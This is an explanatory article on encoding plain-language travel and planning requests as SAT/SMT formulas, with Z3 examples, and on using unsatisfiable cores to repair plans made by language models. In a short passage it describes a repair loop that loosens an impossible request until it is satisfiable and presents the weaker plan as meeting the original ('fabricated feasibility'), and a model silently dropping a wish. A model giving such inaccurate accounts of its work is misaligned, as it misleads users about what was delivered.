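# Turning plain-language constraints into SAT and SMT formulas, and using unsatisfiable cores to repair plans made with language models

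## What are SAT, SMT and unsatisfiable cores, and why pair them with a language model?

SAT and SMT are closely related problems in logic. Both involve deciding whether some choice of values for a formula's unknowns makes the formula true. Programs called solvers do this, and people have long used them in software verification, circuit design and planning. More recently, researchers have connected solvers to language models. The model translates a plain-language request into a formula, and the solver looks for values that satisfy it. If none exist, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a list of requirements that cannot all hold together. The model, or the person who made the request, can use that list as a starting point for repairing the plan.

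Suppose a traveller asks a language model for a three-night trip with a non-stop flight, a four-star hotel and a total cost of at most $900. The model replies with an itinerary that includes arrival at 14:00, a four-star hotel near the centre and a museum the next morning, and ends with a line stating that everything fits the budget. The flight costs $520 and the hotel $150 a night, so the trip comes to $970. The flight is non-stop, the hotel has four stars, and neither price looks unreasonable on its own, so the mistake shows up only when someone adds the numbers. A traveller would therefore want a program that tests the whole plan against every limit at once.

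Mistakes of this sort are common. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and in English. The models had to look up flights, hotels and opening hours in a database and produce a minute-by-minute schedule with costs, which a program then checked. The best model tested, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, averaged 85.8 out of 100 when partial successes counted, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. A single overspent budget or overlap in the schedule makes a plan incorrect. In the March 2026 update of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.5% fully correct plans with a slightly lower partial score, 83.2, evidently because its errors fell on fewer plans. The partial score is therefore a poor guide to how many plans a traveller could use. Newer models have since come out, so 61.5% probably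 doesn't reflect the current state of the art.

The benchmark's designers adjusted the data so that every task has a solution, but real requests sometimes have none, as with the $900 trip above. A solver can prove that no plan exists, but a model's failure to find one does not. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a recent experiment with planning agents, allows the agent five invalid submissions before the episode ends, and its instructions note that this outcome "does not establish infeasibility".

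### Formulas, SAT and SMT

A Boolean variable has one of two values, true or false. A Boolean formula combines such variables with "and", "or" and "not". Solvers usually work on formulas in a standard shape, a series of clauses that must all be true, where a clause is a set of variables or negated variables joined by "or". Let N stand for "take the non-stop flight" and O for "take the one-stop flight". The rule that the traveller takes exactly one of them needs two clauses:

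(N or O) and (not N or not O)

The first clause rules out taking neither flight and the second rules out taking both, which leaves two of the four possible combinations of values. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether at least one combination satisfies every clause. Two variables are easy to check by hand, but 30 variables have more than a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles the number.

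Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, which means roughly that a fast method for every SAT formula would also yield fast methods for many other search problems. Nobody knows such a method. Solvers still routinely handle formulas with millions of symbols, because they can rule out large blocks of combinations at once, but some small formulas remain too hard for them to solve.

Prices and arrival times are awkward to express using only true and false. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, adds numbers, arithmetic, text strings and other kinds of data. A "theory" fixes what the symbols mean, such as that + is addition and that the unknowns are whole numbers. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that defines a common input language for SMT solvers, describes the problem as finding out whether a formula can be true under such a theory.

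The choice of theory can change the answer. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025) start their tutorial in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* with a school puzzle: in 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The equations are a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and the solver returns a = 18, b = 14. They then invite the reader to change 22 to 20, which forces a = 50/3. The puzzle now has a solution only if ages may be fractions. The solver's answer is correct for whichever formula it is given, but it doesn't show which formula matches what the puzzle's writer meant.

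### What a solver's answer guarantees

An SMT solver gives one of three answers. "Satisfiable" means that it has found values that make the formula true, which it can print on request. For a trip, those values make up the plan, including the flight and the hotel. "Unsatisfiable" means that it has proved that no such values exist. "Unknown" means that the search ended without a result, because time or memory ran out or because the solver's methods do not cover that kind of formula.

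A solver is *sound* if its definite answers are always right, meaning that the values it returns satisfy the formula and any formula it reports as unsatisfiable has no solution. A solver is *complete* for a class of formulas if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer on every formula in that class. A bug can make a solver unsound, but checking its proofs is a partial remedy. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the widely used open-source solver cvc5, explains that some solvers can print a proof of unsatisfiability, which a separate program can check step by step.

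Completeness depends on the kind of constraint. Barrett and colleagues set out the boundaries for arithmetic:

- Linear arithmetic, in which unknowns are added together and multiplied only by fixed numbers, is decidable. That is, a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer. This holds for whole numbers and for real numbers.
- Once unknowns multiply each other, real numbers remain decidable, at a cost that can grow doubly exponentially. For whole numbers the problem is undecidable, so no complete procedure can exist.
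- Statements about "every" object, combined with functions whose meaning is left open, are undecidable as well.

Most trip constraints are of the easy, linear kind. For example, the cost of three nights at an unknown nightly rate is linear. If the number of nights is also unknown, the cost is a product of two unknowns, which is not linear. But if the traveller will stay at most a week, the encoding can list the seven possible lengths of stay, and the cost is linear in each case.

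A decidable problem can also take a long time to solve. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models write code for Z3, an SMT solver. They argue that the method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, because the solver is sound and complete. But in their experiments they stopped the solver after 30 minutes per request, and a request that hits that limit gets neither a plan nor a proof that no plan exists.

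Their results show the limits of the solver's guarantee. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, GPT-4 alone had a success rate of 0.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 10% even when given all the relevant information. With the solver, the success rate on the 1,000 test requests was 93.9%. These models date from 2024 and the gap would look different today, but the 6.1% failure rate is a more lasting finding. The requests in that test had solutions, so a sound and complete solver with unlimited time and a correct formula would have scored 100%. The failures must therefore come from either the time limit or the formula and data that the solver received.

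The formula that represents the request is called the *encoding*, and both guarantees hold only for the encoding. If the model omits the four-star requirement, the solver will accept the non-stop flight with a three-star hotel at $790 and report "satisfiable", even though that trip doesn't meet the request.

### A small trip with a conflict in it

The traveller's three-night trip has two possible flights and two possible hotels:

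| Option | Price | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop flight | $520 | 14:00 |
| One-stop flight | $310 | 11:00 |
| Four-star hotel | $150 a night | |
| Three-star hotel | $90 a night | |

The full request contains five wishes. Each is a *constraint*, a condition that an acceptable plan must meet:

- C1: the total cost is at most $900.
- C2: the flight is non-stop.
- C3: the hotel has four stars.
- C4: the trip includes a visit to a museum.
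- C5: the traveller arrives by noon.

The total is the price of the flight plus three nights at the hotel, and the museum is free. That leaves only four combinations to consider:

| Flight and hotel | Total | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, four-star | $520 + $450 = $970 | C1, C5 |
| Non-stop, three-star | $520 + $270 = $790 | C3, C5 |
| One-stop, four-star | $310 + $450 = $760 | C2 |
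| One-stop, three-star | $310 + $270 = $580 | C2, C3 |

Every row breaks at least one of C1, C2 and C3. These three constraints cannot all hold, whatever the traveller decides about museums and arrival times, so they form an unsatisfiable core. Any two of them can hold together, as the first three rows show, so no single wish looks unreasonable by itself.

A core is a set of constraints that clash *given everything else in the encoding*. SMT-LIB allows assertions to be labelled or unlabelled, and a core lists only labelled ones. In the trip, C1 to C5 are labelled, which makes them *tracked constraints*. The prices, the arrival times and the rule for adding up the cost are unlabelled *background facts*. This is convenient because the traveller can change a wish but not the price of a flight. However, it also hides errors in the background facts. Suppose the non-stop flight costs $420 but someone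 entered $520. The true total is $870, so C1, C2 and C3 do not really clash, but the solver can still return those three as a core, which would not include the mistyped price.

One core may not cover everything that is wrong. The non-stop flight lands at 14:00, so C2 and C5 also conflict, whatever the budget. A traveller who sees only the first core and raises the limit to $970 will still have an impossible request. A core may also include constraints that play no part in the conflict. According to cvc5's documentation, solvers try to keep cores small but do not promise the smallest possible. C1 to C4 together would be a valid core, even though the museum constraint plays no part in the conflict.

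### From request to repair

Solvers and language models are worth combining because each does what the other cannot. A solver cannot interpret "somewhere nice, not too expensive", and few travellers have the training to write formulas for it. A language model interprets such requests well and writes the code, but its claim that a plan fits the budget is only generated text. Hao and colleagues argued partly from the weakness of the models of their day at combining many constraints, which is less persuasive now. The solver's ability to prove that no plan exists remains a stronger reason, because even a model that nearly always finds a plan when there is one leaves the user unsure whether one exists when it finds none.

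Put together, the parts form a loop:

```
request --> encoding --> solver --+--> satisfiable:   plan
   ^           ^                  |
   |           |                  +--> unknown:       no verdict
   |           |                  |
   |           |                  +--> unsatisfiable: core --> repair
   |           |                                                  |
   +-----------+--------------------------------------------------+
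```

In the version by Hao and colleagues, the model first writes the encoding steps in English, then turns each step into Python code that calls Z3. If Z3 finds the constraints unsatisfiable, the model receives the core and can look up more data before it suggests a change. In one of their examples, the core showed that the first flight was invalid. The model searched, found no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, and proposed another destination. The traveller may accept, refuse or suggest something else. The model then edits the code, and the solver runs again.

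What the loop ought to change depends on what is at fault, and there are three candidates.

The **encoding** can be wrong. Suppose the traveller asked only for a non-stop flight within $900, and the model added a four-star hotel. The solver correctly reports that the formula has no solution, even though the trip with the three-star hotel costs $790 and would have been acceptable. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes a real case, in which a model encoded the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The encoding allowed for eight stages and treated them as eight crossings. The first stage is the starting position, so there should have been seven crossings. Eight crossings return the boat to the shore where it began, but the puzzle requires it to end on the far shore. Once the model had corrected the count, the solver found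 a solution. The puzzle itself needed no change, so the user need not be told about a repair like this.

The **request** can be impossible, as with C1, C2 and C3 if the traveller did ask for all three and the prices are right. The formula is then accurate, and correcting it would be a mistake. The traveller has to decide whether to give something up or pay $70 more.

The **plan** can also be wrong when the request and the encoding are both sound. If the traveller cares only about the budget and the four stars, a trip with the one-stop flight meets both requirements for $760. If the model writes the itinerary itself and picks the non-stop flight, the plan is wrong, and swapping the flight repairs it. This kind of error occurs when the model writes the plan and the solver only checks it. When the solver builds the plan from the encoding, the plan always satisfies the encoding, so if the traveller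 is unhappy with it, either the encoding is faulty or nobody mentioned one of the traveller's wishes.

The first two faults are hard to tell apart from inside the loop. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which works with clingo, a solver for a related rule-based logic, observes that the solver returns only "unsatisfiable" both for a translation with an invented constraint and for a faithful translation of an impossible problem. The paper's method gives the model the core, which helps a good deal because comparing three constraints with the wording of a request is far easier than comparing thirty. Somebody still has to make that comparison, since the core {C1, C2, C3} is the same whether the traveller asked for four stars or the model made them up. A loop that mistakes an impossible request for a faulty encoding will keep loosening the formula until the solver finds a solution, and may then present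 the three-star hotel as though it met the original request. Such a supposed solution to a problem that has none is called fabricated feasibility.

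## How does a request in plain language become a formula?

A person or language model writing an encoding must first decide what the solver can choose. In the three-night trip, it can choose the flight, the hotel and whether to visit the museum, so each becomes a variable with a type. The writer then adds background facts that define how the arrival time and total cost depend on those choices. Finally, the writer adds each of the traveller's wishes as a separate constraint with its own label.

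The whole trip fits into a short program for Z3, written in its Python interface:

```python
from z3 import *

nonstop, fourstar, museum = Bools("nonstop fourstar museum")
arrival, total = Ints("arrival total")

s = Solver()
s.add(arrival == If(nonstop, 14, 11))
s.add(total == If(nonstop, 520, 310) + 3 * If(fourstar, 150, 90))

s.assert_and_track(total <= 900, "C1")
s.assert_and_track(nonstop, "C2")
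s.assert_and_track(fourstar, "C3")
s.assert_and_track(museum, "C4")
s.assert_and_track(arrival <= 12, "C5")

print(s.check())
print(s.unsat_core())
```

After the import, the first line declares three Boolean variables. There are only two flights, so `nonstop` can represent the choice between them. If it is false, the traveller takes the one-stop flight. `fourstar` does the same for the hotel. The next line declares two whole-number variables, the arrival hour and the total in dollars. `Solver()` creates an empty collection of constraints, and each `s.add` adds a background fact. The expression `If(nonstop, 14, 11)` equals 14 when `nonstop` is true and 11 otherwise, so the arrival hour depends on the flight. The line below it makes the total depend on the flight and three nights in the chosen hotel.

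The five `assert_and_track` lines add the wishes C1 to C5, each with its own label. `s.check()` runs the solver, which reports `unsat`, and the last line prints a core. If the program joined all five wishes with "and" under one label, the solver would still report `unsat`, but the core would contain only that label and wouldn't show which wishes conflict.

Some requests also have an objective, a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. Suppose the traveller asks only to arrive by noon and spend at most $900. Two trips qualify, at $760 and $580, and the solver may return either. Replacing `Solver()` with `Optimize()` and adding `s.minimize(total)` makes it return the $580 trip.

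Missing background facts matter more when a request includes an objective, because the solver then looks for the plan that best meets the objective among all those the encoding allows. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, give the example of a company that buys coffee beans, roasts them and ships them to cafés as cheaply as possible. If the encoding omits the fact that quantities cannot be negative, the solver can cut costs by shipping negative amounts of coffee. Few people would think to state this fact in a request, so the language model has to supply it.

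### The same trip in pure SAT

A SAT solver accepts only true/false variables, so the arithmetic has to go somewhere else. With N and O for the two flights as before, let F and T stand for the four-star and three-star hotels, and M for the museum. The trip becomes nine clauses:

| Part of the request | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Exactly one flight | (N or O), (not N or not O) |
| Exactly one hotel | (F or T), (not F or not T) |
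| C1: at most $900 | (not N or not F) |
| C2: non-stop | N |
| C3: four stars | F |
| C4: museum | M |
| C5: arrive by noon | not N |

The clause for C1 contains no prices, so somebody has to work out the four totals in advance, find that only the non-stop flight with the four-star hotel exceeds $900, and forbid that pair. If the price of the flight drops to $420, the Z3 program needs one new number, but in this encoding the clause for C1 must be removed.

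The lists also grow quickly. For 20 flights, "exactly one" takes one long clause and 190 short ones, one for each pair. Counting constraints can take far more. "At least two of museums A, B and C" needs only three clauses, (A or B), (A or C) and (B or C), but "at most five of these 20 sights" takes 38,760 if each one forbids a particular group of six. Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables with meanings such as "the plan includes at least three of the first ten sights". Similar variables can encode binary addition, which is how a budget over many items is expressed in SAT.

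Software such as the Python library CPMpy can do this conversion. CPMpy translates constraint models with whole-number unknowns for SMT, SAT and several other kinds of solver. *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models to CP/SMT/ILP/PB/SAT solvers with CPMpy* (2026) notes that the best choice of encoding is still a research question. The choice affects speed, but a correct conversion doesn't change which trips are acceptable, so a language model can write `total <= 900` and the library can generate the clauses.

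### Plans whose steps have an order

So far the trip is a set of choices without any order. Many plans are sequences in which one action makes the next one possible. Suppose the museum does not admit luggage, so the traveller has to leave a bag at the hotel first. "The traveller has a bag" is then true at one moment and false at another, which a single variable cannot express. The encoding needs a copy of each variable for every time step:

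```
start:          bag[0], not seen[0]
goal:           seen[2]

for t = 0 and t = 1:
  one action:     exactly one of drop[t], visit[t]
  preconditions:  drop[t]  -> bag[t]
                  visit[t] -> not bag[t]
  effects:        drop[t]  -> not bag[t+1]
                  visit[t] -> seen[t+1]
  frame axioms:   (bag[t] and not bag[t+1])   -> drop[t]
                  (not seen[t] and seen[t+1]) -> visit[t]
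                  not bag[t] -> not bag[t+1]
                  seen[t]    -> seen[t+1]
```

An arrow means that if the left side holds, the right side must hold too. The traveller starts with a bag, so `visit[0]` is impossible and `drop[0]` must be true. That makes `bag[1]` false, so the traveller can't drop the bag again and `visit[1]` must be true. The visit makes `seen[2]` true, which satisfies the goal. The solver returns these values, and the true action variables, read in order, are the plan.

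The frame axioms state what stays unchanged. A human reader takes them for granted, but without them the formula allows `seen` to become true while the traveller is dropping off the bag. The solver could then return a one-step plan in which the traveller never enters the museum.

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this method, planning as satisfiability, in 1992. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz recalls that it began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and did not look like a practical way to plan. It looked practical by 1996, when Kautz and Selman (1996) used it to find a shortest plan for rearranging 19 blocks. The search took about 16 minutes and produced a 36-step plan, while the rival planner Graphplan had no solution after ten hours. Their 1992 encoding listed the facts that each action leaves unchanged. Their later encodings, like the example above,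 instead list the actions that could have caused each change. This style also allows several actions to share a time step.

The number of steps, or *horizon*, is fixed before the solver starts. With a horizon of one, the museum example is unsatisfiable because `seen[1]` requires `visit[0]`, which requires that the traveller has no bag at the start. A two-step plan does exist, so "unsatisfiable" means at most that no plan fits within the horizon. If the encoding requires an action at every step and has no "wait" action, it means only that no plan has exactly that length. This is why the river puzzle in the previous section had no solution with eight crossings, although seven are enough.

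The usual remedy is to test plan lengths of zero, one, two and so on until a formula is satisfiable, as Rintanen explains in *Planning and SAT* (2021). This finds a shortest plan, but the last few unsatisfiable formulas often take far longer to solve than the first satisfiable one, so Rintanen also describes methods that work on several lengths at once.

Neither approach stops by itself when no plan exists at any length. Proving this requires an upper bound on the length of a shortest plan. The museum example has two facts, `bag` and `seen`, so it has at most four states. A shortest plan never returns to an earlier state, so it has at most three steps, and failure at every length up to three would prove that no plan exists. With 30 facts, the same argument gives a bound of more than a billion steps.

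In practice, someone picks the maximum number of steps. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) prompts a model to write Z3 planning code with the number of allowed steps set to 100. That limit may well be generous for the problems in question, but an `unsat` from such a program only rules out plans of up to 100 steps.

SMT adds clock time to this scheme. In the encodings that Rintanen describes, each step has a numerical time as well as an index, and an action's effect occurs at a step whose time is exactly the action's duration after its start. A plan can then include both a three-hour flight and a 20-minute taxi ride without a separate step for every minute.

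### How much of the encoding should the model write?

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration with language models, compared three ways of using OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on reasoning problems. The model could reason in words, write a program that computes the answer step by step, or write only the conditions, as Python-style formulas with comments, and leave the solving to Z3. On a set of school word problems that lead to systems of equations, the three methods scored 46.5%, 43.4% and 69.4% respectively. The broader collection from which those problems came includes many that can be worked out from start to finish, and there the step-by-step program scored slightly higher than the formulas solved by Z3, at 72.7% against 71.8%.

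Part of the gain came from writing the conditions down as formulas, since the model scored 54.5% on the equation problems when it wrote the formulas and then solved them itself in words. The rest came from the solver, which also warned when the formulas conflicted or allowed several answers. The system gave no answer in those cases, and 77.1% of the answers it did give were right, against 45.2% for the step-by-step programs. For trips, several acceptable plans are normal and not a sign of error. Ye and colleagues ran the solver once per problem and left using these warnings for repair to future work.

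Later systems differ mainly in how much the model has to write. For the $900 limit, the options look like this:

| Route | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct SMT-LIB | `(assert (! (<= total 900) :named C1))`, plus all declarations and facts |
| Solver code | `s.assert_and_track(total <= 900, "C1")`, inside a complete program |
| Fixed vocabulary | `total <= 900`, using only names that already exist |
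| Fixed encoding | `{"max_total": 900}` |

**Direct SMT-LIB** gives the model full freedom, and the resulting file runs on any solver that accepts the standard. However, small mistakes can make the file invalid. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) shows a small Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, that declared a symbol as a constant and then applied it as a function, wrote `True` where the language requires `true`, and tried a series of logic names, one of which does not exist, until its ten turns ran out. A version trained for the task used Z3's error message to move the missing declarations to the top and finished in four turns.

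It helps to give the model a fixed layout. The prompt in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) requires five sections: declarations, domain constraints, each requirement under its own name, a check of each requirement, and a check of all of them together. The individual checks test, among other things, whether anything could violate the requirement, since a requirement that nothing can violate has no effect. Another option is to have a program write the solver syntax. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), small models write facts, rules and a query in a simple standard format, and a conventional parser converts them to SMT-LIB.

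The travel planner of Hao and colleagues used **solver code**. A Python program can read a table of 500 flights and create the variables in a loop, whereas writing them out by hand would be tedious and error-prone. Models have also been trained on a great deal of Python. *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025) compared Python modelling libraries with MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. Every model tested exceeded 60% accuracy when using CPMpy with its documentation in the prompt, while the best result in MiniZinc was 57.3%. The drawback is that somebody has to run code written by a model, and that code can do more than solve constraints.

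*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) found that ordinary Python beat SMT code in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. But *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) finds that models asked for ordinary Python start solving the problem themselves, instead of only formalising it, more often than those asked for Z3 code. The gap was widest on a task of scheduling meetings with friends, where the measure of this behaviour was 0.20 higher in Python than in Z3. In Z3 the solver picks the order of the meetings, while in Python the model has to program the search for that order.

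LLMFP, the system in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, tries to make solver code reliable by splitting the work into stages:

1. The model describes the goal, the variables and the constraints in English. For tasks like the coffee problem, it goes through the variables in pairs to find conditions that nobody stated.
2. It fills in a record for each variable: its name, whether the solver chooses it, how many values it holds, where its data come from, what it means and which requirement applies to it. For plans with an order, the records also cover actions and how each fact changes between time steps.
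3. It writes Python code for Z3, with up to five further attempts if the code crashes.
4. After the solver has run, the model puts the result into a fixed format and comments on whether it makes sense.
5. It judges the first three stages, rewrites the first one it considers wrong, and continues from there, for at most five rounds.

Hao, Zhang and Fan measured how often each method produced an optimal plan. On five tasks with many constraints, such as the coffee problem, LLMFP reached 79.1% with GPT-4o and 80.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On four tasks with ordered steps, such as stacking blocks, it reached 87.5% and 91.8%. When the same models wrote Z3 code without the stages, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the first group and 1.0% on the second, while Claude scored 62.4% and 0%. The variable records mattered most for ordered steps, where removing them cut GPT-4o's score from 87.5% to 0.1%.

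Those models are from 2024, and current ones write much better code, so the stages probably matter less now. Failures caused by ambiguous wording may last longer. For example, some of the coffee questions ask what led to the decision to use a certain supplier. The benchmark's expected encoding forbids that supplier, presumably to compare costs, but a reader could just as reasonably write an encoding that requires it. Adding one worked example for each type of question improved the coffee results by 24.2%.

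With **a fixed vocabulary**, the model can combine the supplied names freely but cannot invent new ones. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for propositional logic, the logic of true/false variables. One of its examples is the requirement that if the temperature is too high and the cooling is offline, an emergency shutdown or an alarm must follow. Given the symbols T, C, S and A, GPT-4o-mini should write (T and C) -> (S or A). A conventional program then converts the formula into clauses by the Tseitin method, which keeps the result short by adding a helper variable for each sub-formula, and passes the clauses to a SAT solver. These later steps use no language model, so the same formula always produces the same verdict.

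On 2,100 specifications, the verdict matched the reference answer 94.46% of the time. Accuracy was 99.81% on satisfiable specifications but only 89.13% on unsatisfiable ones. This gap is consistent with the model sometimes dropping or weakening a condition, which leaves a satisfiable formula satisfiable but can make an unsatisfiable one satisfiable too. A correct verdict also does not prove that the formula is correct.

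Liu and colleagues add a filter that translates each formula back into English and rejects it if the wording differs too much from the original. At their chosen threshold, the filter kept 67.7% of the specifications, and accuracy on those was 94.2%, no better than without the filter. Yet in another of their tables, 98.3% of formulas match the reference in the band with the most similar wording, compared with 54.1% in the band with the least similar. These results seem inconsistent. Liu and colleagues describe the filter as a signal of consistency, not as a test of meaning.

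A vocabulary can also have types, so that software can reject a statement that puts a hotel where a flight belongs. Saraiva and Kirste (2026), in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, had two open-weight models build planning problems through tool calls such as "declare object" and "declare goal", and a planning library checked each call. Over 2,550 problems, 0.24% and 0.59% of the results contained an error, compared with 7.06% and 5.53% when the same models wrote the problem as free text in PDDL, a standard planning language. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls. Building the problem piece by piece may not be the main reason for the improvement, because runs that declared the whole problem in a single call were 99.5% accurate. The problems also came from textbook domains, described mostly in heavily templated English, and the rules for each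 action were already written.

**A fixed encoding** leaves the model the least to do. An expert writes the program once, and the model only fills in values such as the budget and the number of stops, so it cannot forget the cost equation or misplace a bracket. Ishay and Lee (2025) observe in *LLM+AL* that supplying only a goal or a problem instance is much simpler than writing the rules for actions. Their own system has the model write the rules as well, and on the first attempt only 7 of 30 programs ran without syntax errors and 5 gave correct answers.

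The drawback is that the form may lack a field for something the user wants. If the traveller wants a hotel near the river and the form has no field for location, the model may drop the wish without warning. In the benchmark from *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), when the given vocabulary cannot express a goal, the correct output is a short explanation of why. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model first drafts both the rules and the form from a policy document. For each later query, the model is given only the form and extracts the facts, and a fixed mapping handles details such as converting cents to dollars.

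A booking site with a known set of filters has little reason to let a model rewrite the cost equation for every customer. A general assistant may have to plan both trips and staff rotas, so it needs one of the more flexible methods and has to accept more translation errors.

### Phrases that translate badly

Even strong models often make such errors when sentences are logically dense. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested translation into linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "always" and "until". Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 63% to 76% of the sentences, depending on the dataset and on whether the prompt contained examples. Travel requests are usually simpler, but a few everyday phrases are hard to translate because they have more than one reasonable formula.

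The phrase **"about $900"** has to be encoded as a number. With a 5% margin, the limit is $945, and the $970 trip with the non-stop flight and four-star hotel is still too expensive. With a 10% margin, the limit is $990, and the trip is acceptable. The margin therefore determines whether the request is possible, and a model may pick one without telling the traveller. The encoding should set only an upper limit, since few travellers would object to paying $700.

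Encoding **"preferably non-stop"** as an ordinary constraint turns a preference into a demand, and together with the $900 limit and the four stars it makes the request impossible. Leaving it out loses the preference. Z3's `Optimize` offers `add_soft`, which adds a condition to be satisfied if possible, and here the solver would return the one-stop flight with the four-star hotel for $760. If two preferences compete, each needs a weight, and the traveller has probably never thought about how many dollars a non-stop flight is worth.

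The request "non-stop, unless it costs more than $500" has two readings. Suppose the non-stop flight costs $520 and the alternative has one stop. The traveller may take either flight on the first reading, but must take the one-stop flight on the second. The first reading becomes a single condition, that the non-stop fare is over $500 or the chosen flight is non-stop. The second adds the converse, that the chosen flight can be non-stop only if the non-stop fare is $500 or less.

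"Unless" is even harder to translate when information is missing. For example, a request may say "visit the museum unless it is closed" when the data do not include opening hours. In Z3, a variable `closed` with no background fact is free, so the solver may give it whatever value makes the plan work. Answer set programming, the rule-based logic behind the clingo solver, has two kinds of "not", one for "known to be false" and one for "not known to be true". With the second kind, the museum counts as open unless something shows that it is closed. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) found that language models have difficulty telling the two kinds apart.

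Confusing `<` with `<=` has no effect unless a value falls exactly on the limit, so a test on ordinary trips won't reveal the mistake. For example, a flight that lands at 12:00 satisfies "by noon" but not "before noon". The right limit can also depend on the variable's type. If prices are in whole dollars, "under $900" is the same as "at most $899", but if they include cents, "at most $899" wrongly excludes a trip that costs $899.50.

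If the encoding leaves a baggage fee out of the total, the solver treats the fee as zero, and the plan looks cheaper than it is without triggering an error. The formula must also specify whether a limit applies per person or to the whole group. If two people share the four-star room and both take the non-stop flight, the trip costs $1,490 in total but $745 each, so it meets a $900 limit only if the limit is per person, which the traveller may not have specified. Similarly, "at most one museum a day" needs a separate constraint for each day. If the language model writes one constraint over the whole stay instead, it limits a three-night trip to a single museum.

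## How does a solver find the constraints that conflict?

The Z3 program for the three-night trip ends by printing a core. With only four possible trips, a person can find the conflicts by reading a table. A solver instead derives a contradiction from the constraints, and it must record which ones it used to be able to print a core.

### Switching constraints on

The record depends on one extra true/false variable for each tracked constraint, called a selector. Let s1 to s5 be the selectors for C1 to C5. In the SAT version of the trip, where N stands for the non-stop flight, F for the four-star hotel and M for the museum, the five wishes become:

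| Constraint | Clause with its selector |
|---|---|
| C1: at most $900 | (not s1 or not N or not F) |
| C2: non-stop | (not s2 or N) |
| C3: four stars | (not s3 or F) |
| C4: museum | (not s4 or M) |
| C5: arrive by noon | (not s5 or not N) |

If s2 is true, the clause for C2 forces N to be true, so the wish applies; otherwise the clause holds whatever N is, and the wish has no effect. Liffiton and Sakallah use selectors in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* because selectors let an unmodified SAT solver turn constraints on and off. The background facts have no selectors, so they always apply.

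To test all five wishes together, the solver assumes that all five selectors are true. Suppose it takes them in order:

1. It sets s1 to true. The clause for C1 now rules out N and F together, but it forces neither value yet.
2. It sets s2 to true, which makes N true. The clause for C1 then makes F false.
3. It tries to set s3 to true, but with F false, the clause for C3 requires s3 to be false. This is a contradiction.

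The solver then works backwards. F is false because of s1 and N, and N is true because of s2, so the contradiction depends on s1, s2 and s3. The solver can record this as a new clause, (not s1 or not s2 or not s3), which means C1, C2 and C3 cannot all be on. These three constraints are the core. If the solver had started with s5 and then tried s2, it would have found {C2, C5} instead.

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, whose central step is working backwards from a contradiction. On larger problems, the solver also has to guess, for example which of 20 hotels to take. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, it works out which of them caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, takes back some guesses and continues. The new clauses follow from the old ones, so they do not change which plans are acceptable. If a contradiction depends only on the assumed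 selectors, the solver has no guess left to take back, and the constraints behind those selectors form a core.

An SMT solver adds a procedure for arithmetic to a SAT solver. The SAT part treats `total <= 900` as a single true/false variable, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether all the comparisons currently set to true can hold together. If they can't, it returns a set of comparisons that conflict, and the SAT part adds a clause forbidding that set. The solver then extracts cores in the same way as before.

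In Z3's Python interface, `assert_and_track` creates the selectors automatically. In *unsatisfiable cores in z3 python*, de Moura, one of Z3's authors, also describes the longer form, which for two of the wishes looks like this:

```python
c1, c2 = Bools("c1 c2")
s.add(Implies(c1, total <= 900))
s.add(Implies(c2, nonstop))
print(s.check(c1, c2))
```

The last line tests the encoding with both constraints on, while `s.check(c2)` would test it with only C2 on. The solver can therefore test many combinations without changes to the encoding, and it can reuse clauses it learned in earlier tests.

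### Why the first core can be too large

The solver stops at the first contradiction it reaches, and its proof may use constraints that the contradiction doesn't need. Suppose the traveller adds a sixth wish, C6: buy a lounge pass if the flight is non-stop, and not otherwise. A solver could derive from C2 that the flight is non-stop, so the traveller buys a pass, and from C5 that the flight is one-stop, so the traveller doesn't. That is a valid proof that C2, C5 and C6 conflict. But C2 and C5 conflict even without C6, so dropping C6 would not make the trip possible.

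People include unnecessary constraints too. Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery*, give an example in which four statistical test results cannot all be right. According to these tests:

- education and occupation are related;
- they are unrelated once income is taken into account;
- occupation and income are unrelated;
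- education and income are related.

They argue that if income accounts for the whole link between education and occupation, then occupation must be related to income, which contradicts the third result. The argument doesn't use the fourth result, so the four results are a core but not a minimal one.

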